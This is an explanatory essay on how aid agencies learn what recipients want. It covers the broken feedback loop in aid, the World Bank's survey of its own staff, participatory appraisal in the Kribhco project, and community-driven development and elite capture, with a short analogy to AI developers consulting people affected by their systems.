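# What development aid has learned about finding out what recipients want, and what applies to AI

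## Why do aid agencies often not know what recipients want?

Development aid is money, goods and expertise that governments, charities and private donors, mostly in richer countries, provide to improve lives in poorer ones. The government share, called official development assistance, was $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the figures. Aid pays for vaccines, schools, roads, food and legal advice, and is sometimes given as cash. A recipient is a person an aid programme is meant to help. Aid agencies also use the word "beneficiary", which assumes that the programme does help.

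Whether an aid programme helps depends partly on whether its designers know what recipients want, and often they don't. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006), the economist Svensson mostly blames how aid is organised, noting that aid officials are typically well trained and committed to the goals of aid.

### From the taxpayer to the village

When Swedish aid pays for a well, the money comes from Swedish taxpayers. Parliament votes an aid budget, and the Swedish aid agency, Sida, gets a share of it. Sida may give the money to an international body such as the WorldBank, to the poorer country's government or to a charity, which then hires a contractor to drill the well. Hagen (2014), in *Rents and the Political Economy of Development Aid*, traces this chain and notes that every link uses up some of the money. Martens, Mummert and colleagues (2002), in the *Introduction* to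 *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid*, argue that the results of aid depend heavily on the incentives of the people along the chain, which can differ a good deal from their employers' aims.

Money travels down this chain. Very little information about whether the well was any use travels back up.

When customers dislike a shop's bread, they go elsewhere, and the baker loses money even if he never learns why. An elected town council sells nothing, but the people who drive on its roads also pay for them and vote, so councillors can lose their seats over potholes. Svensson describes these residents as having two roles: as clients they use public services, and as citizens they can punish the politicians responsible for bad ones. Aid splits these roles between people in different countries. If Swedish aid funds a village well, Swedish taxpayers can vote their government out but have never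 seen the well. The villagers know how good the well is, but they can't vote in Sweden, and they don't pay for the well, so they can't respond to a bad one by taking their money elsewhere.

Martens calls this a "broken feedback loop", according to Mary Shirley's review of the book for the Independent Institute. Most villagers could in principle complain to their own government instead. But Svensson argues that aid weakens this route too, because officials in aid-dependent countries spend much of their effort persuading agencies to keep giving money, and so listen less to their own population.

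Recipients put little pressure on aid agencies, so other groups have more influence over what agencies do. De Renzio (2016) argues in *Accountability dilemmas in foreign aid* that agencies answer to their own parliaments and domestic pressure groups. Consultants and suppliers in the donor country profit from aid contracts and can lobby the politicians who approve them. Voters at home can't observe results abroad, so politicians advertise the size of the aid budget, and agencies come under pressure to spend all of it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sida, whose evaluation department hired the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and a team of researchers to study the agency from inside. Only 2% of the staff they interviewed said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments spent as much as 40% of their annual budget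 in the last two months of the budget year.

Donors do little to correct any of this. Hagen suggests that many people give largely for the satisfaction of giving, in which case a charity can keep its supporters without showing that it achieved anything. Even donors who care about results would find them very costly to check.

Svensson acknowledges that this account rests mainly on case studies and anecdote, since there was little systematic evidence on how aid organisations behave. Shirley adds that the theory treats everyone in an organisation as responding to incentives in the same way, when training and professional norms also shape what staff do. Both points are fair, but the basic claim doesn't need much theory. Recipients lack the two ordinary ways of making a provider take notice, so an agency that wants to know what they think has to make a deliberate effort to find out, and it gets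 little reward for doing so.

Donors and recipients may also want different things. In another article, Martens argues that if they fully agreed, and if transfers cost nothing to arrange, nobody would need aid agencies. On this view, part of an agency's job is to broker between the two sides. An agency can understand what a village wants and still fund something else, because the donor wouldn't pay for the village's choice.

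### What it means to want something

A preference is a ranking of options. A villager prefers a well to a clinic if she would choose the well when she could have only one. Preference elicitation is any method of finding out how people rank their options. It draws on stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices imply they want. Economists often use preferences as a guide to welfare, or how well a person's life goes, but people can prefer options that are worse for them.

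Suppose a woman in a village tells a surveyor that she wants clean water and would pay for chlorine to treat it. That is her stated preference. Over the next three months she buys none, so her revealed preference seems to be to spend the money on something else. Her children keep getting diarrhoea from untreated water, and the family's welfare would very probably be higher with the chlorine.

When a woman tells a surveyor she wants a product but doesn't buy it, it isn't obvious whether an agency should act on what she said or what she did. She may have said what she thought the surveyor wanted to hear. Or she may have meant it but not bought the product because the shop is an hour's walk away or her husband controls the money. People's choices show only what they prefer among the options they have, and poor people often have few options.

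### The World Bank surveys its own staff

The broken loop is a reason to expect aid staff to hold mistaken beliefs about recipients, but it doesn't prove that they do. The World Bank (2015) tested this on its own staff for that year's *World Development Report*. It invited 4,797 of them to take a survey, and 1,850 (38.6%) answered, 900 at headquarters in Washington and 950 in country offices. It also surveyed residents of Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima, and asked staff to predict how poor people in those cities would respond. The report's overview (World Bank, 2015) defines "poor" here as the bottom third of each city's wealth distribution, so the results don't cover villages.

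In the most quoted result, 42% of the staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree with the statement "Vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization." Only 11% of the poor people sampled there agreed.

The 42% is the share of staff who expected a majority of poor people to agree, and the 11% is the share of poor people who did. The 31-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure how far off the staff were. The other 58% of staff were right not to expect a majority, but an employee among them who guessed 40% would still have been far off. The result shows that a large minority of staff had a badly wrong picture of Nairobi, but not that the typical employee did.

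Accounts of the study tend to omit this distinction. The economist Timothy Taylor, in the Conversable Economist's *Focusing Behavioral Economics on Development Professionals* (2014), read the bars in the vaccine chart as showing that staff expected about 40% of poor people to agree, and concluded that staff had been accurate about Lima. But as the World Bank describes the bars, a match between the staff and Lima figures would not mean that staff were accurate.

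A second question, about control over one's life, asked whether people agreed that "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me." The World Bank gives the results only in a chart, which Taylor reads as showing that staff expected about 20% of the poorest third to agree, when about 80% did. The labelling again leaves some doubt about whether the 20% is an average guess or a share of staff. Whatever the exact size of the error, staff overestimated how much poor people differed from everyone else. They expected a wide gap, but poor residents answered this question and the others much as the middle and top thirds of their cities did. Staff also placed themselves nearer to the better-off.

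World Bank staff weren't wrong everywhere. On the statement "I feel helpless in dealing with the problems of life", Taylor reads the staff as roughly right about Nairobi, too pessimistic about Lima and far too pessimistic about Jakarta. Varun Gauri, one of the report's authors, summed up the findings in the World Bank's *The Story of the 2015 World Development Report*, writing that the staff's models of how poor people think are "sometimes inaccurate".

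The development blog Aid Thoughts raised a different objection in *You just don't get me*. Staff may have been thinking about how much control poor people actually have, which may be very little in a country with weak institutions and no safety net. Poor respondents may also have been unwilling to admit to a stranger that they had little control. If the first possibility is true, the staff's predictions were still wrong, since the team had asked them what poor people would say, but it is harder to conclude that they misunderstood poor people's lives. The second possibility is more serious because it applies to nearly any survey of recipients.

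The survey offers little support for the idea that moving staff out of headquarters would teach them what recipients want. Country-office staff answered much as headquarters staff did, with no significant differences, and staff who worked directly on poverty answered much like those who didn't. The World Bank team concluded that employees shared a mental model that exposure to poverty had not corrected. This may go a little too far, because the country offices were spread across the world, and an economist posted to Hanoi has no particular reason to know what people in Nairobi think about vaccines. A sharper test would compare predictions about Nairobi from staff who live there with predictions from everyone else. Still, the survey does suggest that a posting abroad, by itself, teaches people less about the poor than one might hope.

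Staff and residents also weighed time and money differently. When the team asked staff whether they would drive 45 minutes to save $50 on a watch, fewer said yes the more expensive the watch was. The team asked Nairobi residents the same question about a mobile phone, and their answers did not change with its price in any income group. An official who relies on her own sense of what is worth a trip could therefore wrongly predict whether villagers will walk to a clinic, even if she has no false beliefs about them.

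In another experiment, staff imagined managing a $500 million forest programme that a planned hydropower scheme had made pointless. The more of the budget had already been spent, the more willing they were to spend the rest, and they expected their colleagues to be even more willing. The team interpreted this as evidence of a social norm in favour of spending, which fits what Ostrom's team found at Sida.

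### From plans to participation, trials and cash

In the decades after the Second World War, agencies mostly financed national plans and large works such as roads and dams, and let trained planners decide what a poor country needed. The World Bank retells a case from Lesotho that the anthropologist James Ferguson studied. Planners saw cattle as a commodity and fenced off grassland for "commercially minded" farmers, but local people valued owning cattle more than having cash. Within a year someone had cut the fence and stolen the gates, and the manager's office had burned down. This feedback came after the money had been spent. In the 1990s participation became fashionable. Agencies took up participatory appraisal, in which villagers map and rank their own problems, and gave communities grants to spend on projects they chose. Evidence on results came more slowly, and Svensson wrote in 2006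 that impact evaluations were still rare. Field experiments then spread quickly, as did programmes that gave people cash and let them decide how to use it.

A series of experiments in Kenya tested ways to provide cleaner drinking water. Researchers first had springs covered with concrete, which made the water much cleaner at the source, but people recontaminated it while carrying and storing it. Free chlorine delivered to homes and coupons for buying it in local shops were popular at first, but use then declined. The most cost-effective method was a free chlorine dispenser beside the spring, where people treated the water as they collected it and could see their neighbours doing the same. Interviews seem very unlikely to have revealed what these trials did, even if the villagers had answered honestly.

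Official aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion, the lowest level since 2014. Sub-Saharan Africa lost 26.3% of its direct aid from donor governments in 2025, and the OECD expects a further cut of 11.6% in 2026. The OECD attributes the cuts to tight budgets, geopolitical tension, defence spending and domestic priorities, none of which reflects what recipients thought of the aid. The remaining aid is also becoming harder for recipient countries to oversee. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that only 41% of assistance now appears in recipient countries' national budgets, down from 61% in 2018.

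The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where a few companies make decisions that affect many people, such as which requests an AI system refuses and whose values it follows when people disagree. A paying customer can at least cancel, which is more than most aid recipients can do. But a job applicant whose application is rejected by an employer's AI system has no subscription to cancel. She is an affected non-user, a person whose life an AI system changes though she doesn't use it. She may well live in a country whose government has no authority over the company. Some AI developers have begun to consult the public, and to learn what she wants they would have to go and ask her, much as aid agencies had to do with villagers.

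## Do village meetings and mapping exercises reveal what people want?

Participatory appraisal, a set of mapping and ranking exercises, became fashionable in the 1990s. Its best-known advocate is Robert Chambers, a British development scholar. He and others developed the method because they thought the usual ways of learning about villages worked badly.

City-based officials often relied on brief visits, which Chambers (1994), in *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal*, calls "rural development tourism". Such visitors keep to main roads and village centres, and go where a project is already running. They meet more men than women, and more leaders than poor people. They travel in the cool, dry months, though the hot and wet ones are often harder for the poor. They are also too polite to ask to see the worst conditions. All five biases hide poverty, so more visits of the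 same kind don't cancel them out.

Agencies also used long questionnaires, which were slow and covered only what their designers had thought to ask. *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (Chambers, 1994) describes a case in the Eastern Visayas region of the Philippines, where research staff built a questionnaire around their own idea of the priorities and concluded that farmers' most pressing problem was declining soil fertility. They then spent two years on research, but farmers didn't adopt the results. When staff tried open-ended conversations, they learned that the main problem was a weed called cogon, which forced farmers to leave land fallow for a long time.

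In the 1980s researchers turned such conversations into a method called rapid rural appraisal, but outsiders still took the information away to analyse it. Participatory appraisal emerged in Kenya and India around 1988, and its central idea was that villagers should do the analysis too. Chambers calls this "handing over the stick". By early 1994 participatory appraisal had spread to at least 40 countries.

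### Maps, cards and seeds

To make a social map, a facilitator asks a group of villagers to draw their village, often on the ground with sticks, chalk or coloured powder. They mark landmarks and then every house, and may add seeds or stones to show how many men, women and children live in each. Onlookers can see mistakes and correct them. If the group numbers the houses, the map also gives a full list of households.

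Wealth ranking often starts from that list. The facilitator writes each household's name on a card, and villagers sort the cards into piles from best-off to worst-off, using their own idea of what well-off means. Other villagers then sort the same cards, and the facilitator compares the results. MYRADA, an Indian charity, has separate groups rank the households and then meet to settle their differences.

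Matrix scoring comes closest to eliciting preferences. Suppose a group is choosing which tree to plant. They name three candidates, and the facilitator lists criteria by asking what is good and bad about each. The group then scores each tree on each criterion by placing one to five seeds in the matching square of a grid.

| Tree | Sale price | Building wood | Fodder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
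| Eucalyptus | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Acacia | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Mango | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Eucalyptus wins by one seed if the three criteria count equally, but the group may not think they are equally important. If the group counts fodder double, acacia gets 13, eucalyptus 11 and mango 10.

Suppose the women who collect firewood were busy that day. If they had come, they would have added a column for firewood and given acacia 5, mango 3 and eucalyptus 2. Acacia would then have beaten eucalyptus by 14 to 12, even with all columns weighted equally. The people who did come may have scored every tree honestly and still chosen one that the whole village wouldn't have picked.

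### The Kribhco project in western India

Something like this happened in the Kribhco Indo-British Rainfed Farming Project, which the anthropologist David Mosse describes in *Authority, Gender and Knowledge* (1994). Mosse worked on the project as a consultant and accepts some of the blame for its mistakes. Britain paid for it, and Krishak Bharati Cooperative, a large Indian fertiliser producer, ran it. It aimed to help poor farmers among the Bhil, a tribal people who live where Gujarat, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh meet. The land supported them so poorly that 40–60% of the working population left each year for seasonal work.

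Field staff moved into the area in July 1992 and spent about two months getting to know it. For the first appraisals they looked for small, socially uniform villages with helpful leaders and no known factions, so this was a fairly easy test of the method. Eight to ten outsiders stayed in each village for up to four days. They explained their purpose at a general meeting and had villagers map the settlement. On the second day groups walked out in different directions, interviewed households and drew maps of what they had seen. They presented the maps to a village meeting, which agreed on the main concerns. The third day was for exercises such as scoring trees.

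In one village in Madhya Pradesh, the team had to leave after a day. People there feared for their land, because earlier "development" had meant dams, tree plantations and industry. Staff who walked around drawing maps looked much like land surveyors. When project workers said that villagers would set the goals themselves, some people in the project's villages thought the workers were refusing to admit the project's real aims. Even sitting on the ground, which staff thought was friendly, looked suspicious. One woman told them that "tomorrow you will be sitting on our heads". The team had also befriended the elected village head and other men with outside connections, but the traditional headman had more influence, and he refused to cooperate.

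During the appraisal in a Rajasthan village, farmers used their maps to plot where to protect soil and water, and worked out how much labour it would take. But one of the village's two main descent groups took the lead, and the other was less involved. Few women came to any of the early appraisals, those who did came and went, and they played no part in the planning sessions at the end.

Part of the reason was practical. The team had chosen a season when few families were away, but it was also the weeding season, when women had the least time. The exercises required people to spend hours in a central place, away from home and fields. They often took place in schools and other public spaces, which Bhil women customarily left to men. Drawing maps and charts also looked like men's business. In one village, some women grew bored with the exercises and sang instead.

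Women who did speak in public mostly raised health, children, food and housework, which were acceptable subjects for them. They said little about farming, although they did much of the work, so staff could easily have concluded that women had no views on it.

Mosse thinks the public setting distorted what men said too. The team saw the appraisal as informal, but to villagers it was a formal occasion at which the community had to present itself to important strangers who took notes and might bring money. People in that position tend to talk about what "we" want. Mosse borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "officializing" for the way powerful people present a private interest as everyone's. In one appraisal, the village head wanted the contract to build a school, and education was recorded as a community need. The team recognised his private interest, but staff realised only later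 that many of the other agreed priorities had served dominant families, clans or hamlets. Mosse says they could not have detected this at the time.

The outsiders then added their own errors. Villagers in one place no longer had enough wood to hold up their mud walls, and they complained of "house collapse". The team's summary called the problem "kacca housing", meaning houses made of local materials, which implied that people wanted cement houses. Women had asked for a hospital, a flour mill and a shop, but these requests were easy to drop because they didn't fit the project's categories. Staff also preferred exercises that produced attractive charts, which earned them more credit with colleagues than notes from a conversation.

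### Asking for what is on offer

The appraisals produced a lot of information on crops, soil erosion and fertiliser, but none on villagers' use of government land or their relations with the police or the forest department, although staff knew these were major issues in the area. According to Mosse, villagers saw these matters as outside the project's scope and described their needs in terms of what they thought the project could deliver.

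Mosse (2001), in *'People's knowledge', participation and patronage*, argued that villagers learned how the project planned and what it could supply, and then asked for what it could supply. The project could then present their requests as proof that its plans came from the people. *Reflections on 'participation' as development practice*, a summary of related work on the same project, concludes more broadly that an organisation's own goals and interests determine what participation becomes.

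The villagers' requests were honest, but limited to what a farming project could provide. Asking the project to deal with the police would have wasted their time and might have been dangerous. Their requests may even have been a good guide to which of the project's services they liked best, but it is a mistake to treat them as a list of what the villagers most wanted. An agency could check for other priorities by having someone who offers different services, or has nothing to give, ask the same villagers.

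### Poor practice or a flawed method?

Mosse's 2001 essay appeared in *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a book of criticism edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari. The editors asked whether participatory exercises override legitimate ways communities already make decisions, whether group discussion strengthens people who are already powerful, and whether the fashion for participation has driven out better methods. They also thought practitioners' self-criticism didn't go far enough, because it tends to treat every failure as a reason to improve the technique. Cooke drew on social psychology to argue that a group can go wrong even when no one dominates it. Its members may all support a plan that each privately dislikes, because each thinks the others want it.

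Chambers had conceded much of this in 1994. He wrote that people were already using the participatory label to make bad work look legitimate, that one person or a vocal minority can dominate a group, and that the people who gain power from these exercises tend to be those who already had more. His remedy was better facilitation, with more time, more self-criticism and separate sessions for women and the poor. He also defended groups, saying that some people will discuss a sensitive subject among neighbours but not alone with a stranger, and that individual interviews have their own biases. He thought drawing can help too, because a timid person can put an idea on a map without having to argue for it. His evidence for these claims comes largely from practitioners' reports, though. Experiments that record who speaks at meetings provide a firmer test.

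Other practitioners also blamed careless use. Gilling and Cropley (1993), in *Needs assessment for agricultural development*, drew on the field experience of Britain's Natural Resources Institute. They described teams that drew village maps whether or not anyone needed one, and teams that ranked households by wealth but didn't use the ranking to choose whom to interview. Gilling and Cropley repeated Chambers's own warning, given with Ian Carruthers in 1981, that rapid appraisal done without an open mind may "help sponsors go wrong sooner with greater confidence".

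Some of what went wrong in the Kribhco project was poor practice. A team can avoid the weeding season, bring more female staff, and talk to women at home or in the fields. Mosse recommended changes like these, along with smaller neighbourhood meetings and a delay before any public vote on priorities, and the project soon revised its methods. He also said that his article was not a general case against participatory appraisal. But better facilitators can't remove every problem he described, because a public exercise always has an audience and an agency can't easily hide that it has money to spend.

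Neighbours watching a mapping exercise will correct someone who draws a house in the wrong place, but their presence may also make a woman reluctant to say that she disagrees with the headman. Participatory appraisal is therefore probably better at establishing facts that everyone knows than at discovering what people privately want.

### How accurate are villagers' counts and rankings?

These exercises often get facts right. In 1992 a department of the Christian Medical College in Vellore, south India, surveyed 412 households and classified them by wealth using an index of housing, education, assets and income. Groups of local men and women separately ranked the same households. Chambers reports that the two classifications matched for 62% of households. Senior researchers then examined about half of the mismatches, including by visiting homes, and judged the villagers right in 92% of those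 cases. That is impressive, though it relies on the researchers' judgement. The villagers had also considered things that the survey left out, such as debts and "bad habits", so the two methods weren't measuring quite the same thing.

Villagers also tend to agree with each other about wealth. Across 12 rankings, the researcher Grandin found an average correlation of 0.77 between informants, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since informants can share a prejudice. They may also agree less about other subjects. In a Bangladeshi study, men's and women's groups ranked households' wealth very similarly but classified health similarly in only about 40% of cases.

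Participatory population counts have also done well. An Indian research council compared participatory mapping in 10 villages with an ordinary sample survey of 120, and the mapping came closer to the 1991 census. Chambers acknowledges that such successes may be reported selectively. When four groups using different methods in a Tamil Nadu village all arrived at a population of 355, he excitedly photographed their maps, but he later wondered whether he would have done so if their figures had differed.

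Chambers suggests that rankings agree when the information is common knowledge, people share the same criteria, the subject matters to them, and they see no advantage in giving false answers. These conditions often hold when villagers are asked how many people live in a house, but are much less likely to hold when an agency with a budget asks what the village wants most. A person's wishes may not be common knowledge, and villagers can gain by tailoring their answers to the agency. None of these tests compared the priorities a meeting agreed on with those people held in private.

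Malawi is a useful test of village mapping because people there had something to gain from a high count. In the late 1990s the government began giving free seed and fertiliser to every smallholder household. Its register for 1999 listed 2.89 million rural households, but the 1998 census had found only 1.95 million, with 8.5 million people in them. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Barahona and Levy, 2005) describes an attempt to find out which figure was right. Statisticians drew a random sample of 60 villages, and researchers reached 54 of them. In each village, residents mapped every household, and the researchers then visited each household with a short questionnaire. Scaled up to the whole country, the results implied 2.78 million rural households and 11.5 million people. A later analysis put the number of households at 2.65 million, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.06 to 3.23 million, which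 is entirely above the census figure.

Barahona and Levy concluded that the register was fairly reliable and that the census may have missed about three million people. The government and donors stood by the census, and later figures mostly support it. The National Statistical Office's *2008 Population and Housing Census* (2009) counted 13.1 million people nationwide. If about 85% of them lived in rural areas, the share given in The Nation's *Inside view of rural economic misfortunes*, the rural population was about 11.1 million. That is fewer than the participatory study had estimated eight years earlier, even though the population was growing quickly. The same office ran both censuses and could have undercounted twice, but it seems more likely that the participatory estimate was too high.

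The fault may lie in the government's register rather than the maps, because the statisticians relied on the register to get from 54 villages to a national total. In a chapter of *Revolutionizing Development*, edited by Cornwall and Scoones (2011), Barahona recalls that officials had cut an early version of the beneficiary list to an arbitrary number because it was longer than anyone would accept. Careful mapping in a sample of villages can't correct mistakes in the list that statisticians use to scale up the results.

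A later study in Malawi gave more reassuring results. Villagers sorted cards representing every household by how long its food lasted after the harvest. Barahona and Levy used the results to estimate that 27% of rural households ran seriously short of food before Christmas, and household surveys produced similar results.

Self-interest can also influence the choices people make in these exercises. *How to generate statistics and influence policy using participatory methods in research* (Barahona and Levy, 2003) describes a game in which villagers chose who should receive aid. When they could pick only 10% of households for monthly support, they chose the poorest and most vulnerable. But when they could pick a third of households for free seed and fertiliser, they often added themselves or their relatives after including all the vulnerable people, even though facilitators had told them it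 was only a game.

### Adding up many villages

Even if villages answer honestly, their answers may be impossible to combine. In one Malawian village people classed 77% of households as "poor", and in another only 10%. The second village also used the categories "struggling" and "very, very poor", so nobody could tell which village was worse off. Barahona and Levy solved this in their food study by using the same definitions everywhere, but villagers then had to describe poverty in the researchers' terms.

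The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, which began to appear in 2000, was the most ambitious attempt to combine local exercises. It drew on discussions with more than 60,000 people in about 60 countries, some from earlier studies and some from new fieldwork. Barahona and Levy point out that sites for the World Bank's participatory poverty studies are chosen deliberately instead of at random, and that each community defines poverty for itself. Such studies can show that a complaint comes up in many places and explain its causes, but they can't show what share of poor people would make it.

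In *Voices of the Poor*, whose researchers asked about poverty in general, people repeatedly complained of mistreatment by the police. The Kribhco team had come to talk about farming, and although its staff knew that the police were a problem in the area, villagers never included them in their maps or rankings.

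## Whose wishes win when a community decides?

In the Kribhco project, villagers listed their priorities but outsiders kept control of the money. In community-driven development, a government or aid agency gives a village a grant, and the village chooses a project, such as a well or a stretch of road, and manages the work itself. Mansuri and Rao (2013), in *Localizing Development*, put the World Bank's spending on local participation at almost $85 billion over a decade. The two main forms of participation were community projects and giving local governments more money and power.

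### Village committees and their grants

Casey (2018), in *Radical Decentralization*, reviewed seven large programmes, five of them in countries that were at war or had recently been. The programmes follow roughly the same steps. The village first forms a committee, by secret ballot in some countries and however it likes in others. A facilitator from the programme trains the committee, explains the rules and encourages people who normally stay away to come to meetings. Most programmes also reserve committee seats for women and other excluded groups or require their signatures on payments. Residents propose projects and choose one or more, and the committee organises construction and keeps the accounts. The agency pays the grant in instalments and usually expects the village to contribute about 10%.

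The grants are small, averaging about $5 per person a year. GoBifo ("Move Forward"), in Sierra Leone, gave each village $4,677, and a facilitator spent a total of about six months there over three and a half years. The programme spent roughly as much on training, facilitation and administration as on the grants. At the other extreme, the first phase of Tuungane ("Let's Unite"), in the Democratic Republic of Congo, offered only four days of technical training.

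The economic case for letting communities decide is that villagers know things officials don't. In the Philippine villages that the economists Labonne and Chase studied, roads, water, health, electricity and livelihoods were each the top priority for at least 10% of people. An official in the capital would struggle to guess which village wanted what. A village well mostly serves that village, so neighbouring villages lose little if its residents choose alone.

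But the headman also knows which project would suit him best, and often nobody outside the village is checking. The risk is elite capture, in which local leaders or wealthier people take a programme's benefits or steer its decisions in their favour. The economist Pranab Bardhan argued that handing decisions to villages works only if somebody also tries to change who holds power there. Facilitators and quotas are supposed to do this.

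Mansuri and Rao doubt that outsiders can easily bring about such a change. They distinguish organic participation, in which civic groups organise themselves, sometimes against the government, from induced participation, which governments and donors try to create through projects. Women who march to the district office to demand a well already have leaders and a cause, while a village that forms a committee because the grant rules require one may have neither. Community-driven development is induced, and Hatlebakk (2022), in *Community driven development in fragile contexts*, finds the name strange for projects that outsiders pay for and monitor against their own goals.

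### Deciding and taking

The term "elite capture" covers both leaders controlling a decision and leaders stealing from a project. A headman who insists on putting the well near his own house controls the decision, but everyone may still get water. Another headman may let the village vote and then sell a third of the cement. Several experiments suggest that leaders who influence a choice are often not stealing.

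Afghanistan's National Solidarity Program paid villages an average of $33,000 for projects run by elected councils. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, randomly assigned 250 of its villages either to choose their projects by secret ballot or to have the council choose after a consultation meeting. In villages that voted, the projects were less like those that elite men preferred and stood further from the headman's house. So leaders were steering the choice at meetings. But according to Casey, villages that voted didn't finish their projects any faster, nor did their households benefit more.

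This doesn't prove that elite influence is harmless. Half of the programme's project money went on irrigation and transport, and neither had measurable benefits in its own sector, so a headman could have moved a road without doing much measurable harm. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders were diverting a large share of the money and that a secret ballot would have stopped them.

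Casey and two colleagues tested for theft more directly in Sierra Leone. They gave a large plastic tarpaulin, with no conditions on its use, to each of the 236 villages in their study, half of which had received GoBifo grants. People could use it to dry the village's grain or to patch the chief's roof. When the team returned unannounced several weeks later, 90% of the villages were using the tarpaulin, and 86% of those had put it to a public purpose. Some 57% of households said they had benefited from it directly. GoBifo villages did no better or worse than the others.

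The same team offered each village a thank-you present, either bags of salt or a crate of batteries, and discreetly recorded how people chose. In villages without the programme, men spoke twice as often as women. About 20 women typically attended, and only two spoke. Yet in these villages a valuable object mostly ended up in public use.

Missing money, though, is harder to see than a tarpaulin on a chief's roof. Casey reports that researchers couldn't account for 13% of project funds in Sierra Leone and 27% in Indonesia. In an experiment on village roads in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken found that handing out invitations to accountability meetings raised attendance by 40% but didn't noticeably reduce the missing money. Raising the chance of a government audit reduced it by 8 percentage points. Getting more villagers to meetings may be a poor way to prevent theft, even where it gives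 them more say over what to build.

Some evidence also suggests that chiefs take less when someone else is in charge. Duchoslav's master's thesis, *Limiting Elite Capture in Community Driven Development* (2013), used a trial in 56 villages near a national park in Sierra Leone, each of which received about $575 worth of support. In some villages the chief managed the project with the youth and women's leaders, and in others three household heads picked by lottery managed it. Villages often set aside part of the budget as cash for "labour", which people generally understood to be a payment to the chief. These payments were lower where the lottery had chosen the managers, but the projects were no more successful. The measure is indirect, and some villagers may have considered the payment legitimate. Hatlebakk makes a similar point about aid in general, that villagers may accept a leader taking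 a cut if they think his efforts brought the project to the village.

New institutions can increase embezzlement if nobody knows who is responsible. In Afghanistan, researchers compared how elected councils and customary leaders handed out food aid. Councils with a clear mandate reached poor households better than customary leaders did, but performed no better on four other measures. Villages that had a council but hadn't put it in charge had more embezzlement and less participation than villages with only customary leaders.

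Even an honest chief can cost a village money if other residents are better at applying for grants. Years after GoBifo began, local governments in Sierra Leone ran a competition for small infrastructure grants, and chiefs would normally have led their villages' applications. Villagers named five highly skilled residents, who sat a written test alongside the chief. In randomly chosen villages, researchers then encouraged people to let the top scorer lead the application. According to Hatlebakk, those villages wrote better applications and were more likely to win.

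### How much capture costs the poor

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, tried to measure how much poor people lose when leaders take benefits. They surveyed 3,998 households in 400 Indonesian villages and asked residents to name the local leaders and their relatives. They compared households with similar consumption to see who received cash, health insurance and subsidised rice from the government.

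People in formal positions and their relatives were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to get the cash, 8 points more likely to get the insurance and 3 points more likely to get the rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to get each benefit. So whether elites captured these programmes depends on which elites one counts. In a 2013 version of the paper, Alatas and colleagues found that the formal leaders gained their advantage when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of who should get them.

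A short calculation shows why the loss is small. Formal leaders and their relatives were at most 15% of the population. For health insurance, their 8-point advantage compares with an overall chance of about 42% of being covered. And they consumed only 9% more than other households. Multiplying these gives

0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003.

With capture, the average insurance recipient was therefore about 0.3% richer than the average recipient would have been without it. In a fuller simulation, which counts an extra dollar as worth more to a poor household, ending capture by formal leaders would have brought the programmes only about half a percentage point closer to the gains from perfect targeting. Collecting better data on who was poor would have brought them 7 to 17 points closer.

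The result depends heavily on the 9%. If leaders had consumed twice as much as their neighbours, the same calculation would give about 3%, which is ten times larger but still modest. A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only leaders who wrongly receive one ordinary share, not those who steal the whole village grant. The finding therefore applies better to household benefits elsewhere than to construction projects.

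Alatas and colleagues also ran an experiment on a newer cash programme, in which some villages chose the recipients at a meeting. Half the meetings were open to everyone, and for the other half, the hamlet head invited only five to eight leaders. Neither kind of meeting favoured leaders' families. The programme reached only about 12% of households, and the researchers suggest that a leader's family can pass more easily for one of average means than for one of the poorest in the village.

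### A vote that changed satisfaction more than projects

If leaders dominate meetings, letting everyone vote is an obvious remedy. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, tested this in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for grants from the Kecamatan Development Program, a national scheme financed by a World Bank loan. Each village put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. A forum of representatives from several villages later decided which to fund.

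Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by direct vote and 32 to choose at the usual meetings. About 48 people came to a typical meeting, many of them officials or neighbourhood heads. An average of 807 people per village voted, or 79% of those eligible. In both groups, smaller meetings in each hamlet had already drawn up the list of options.

The votes hardly changed what villages asked for in the general proposal. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in villages that voted and 61% in those that held meetings. But people in the villages that voted were much happier with the projects. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, the share who said they would benefit was 18 points higher, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food was 17 points higher.

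Satisfaction was higher in villages that voted, even after Olken controlled for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's own favourite, so differences in the projects didn't fully explain the result. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the project matched people's wishes, a vote raised the average answer by about 0.06. This was roughly the same as the 0.055 increase associated with getting one's favourite type of project. Getting the project in one's own hamlet was associated with an increase of about 0.10. An agency that looked only at satisfaction scores therefore couldn't tell whether it had chosen the kind of project people most wanted or had raised satisfaction by holding a vote.

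Olken's team finished its interviews before the forum made its decisions, so no one yet had a project to be satisfied with. The forum then funded only 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the 49 women's proposals. People in villages that voted were 10 points more likely to say they would use the proposed project, but most of those projects weren't funded in that round.

Even so, the satisfaction was probably real. Only women could vote on the women's proposal, and only women became clearly more satisfied with it. Villagers' opinions of the president and the village head didn't change, so the vote hadn't simply put everyone in a better mood. People can reasonably value having a say even when the result is the same, and may accept a decision more readily because of it, but that benefit is separate from getting the project they wanted.

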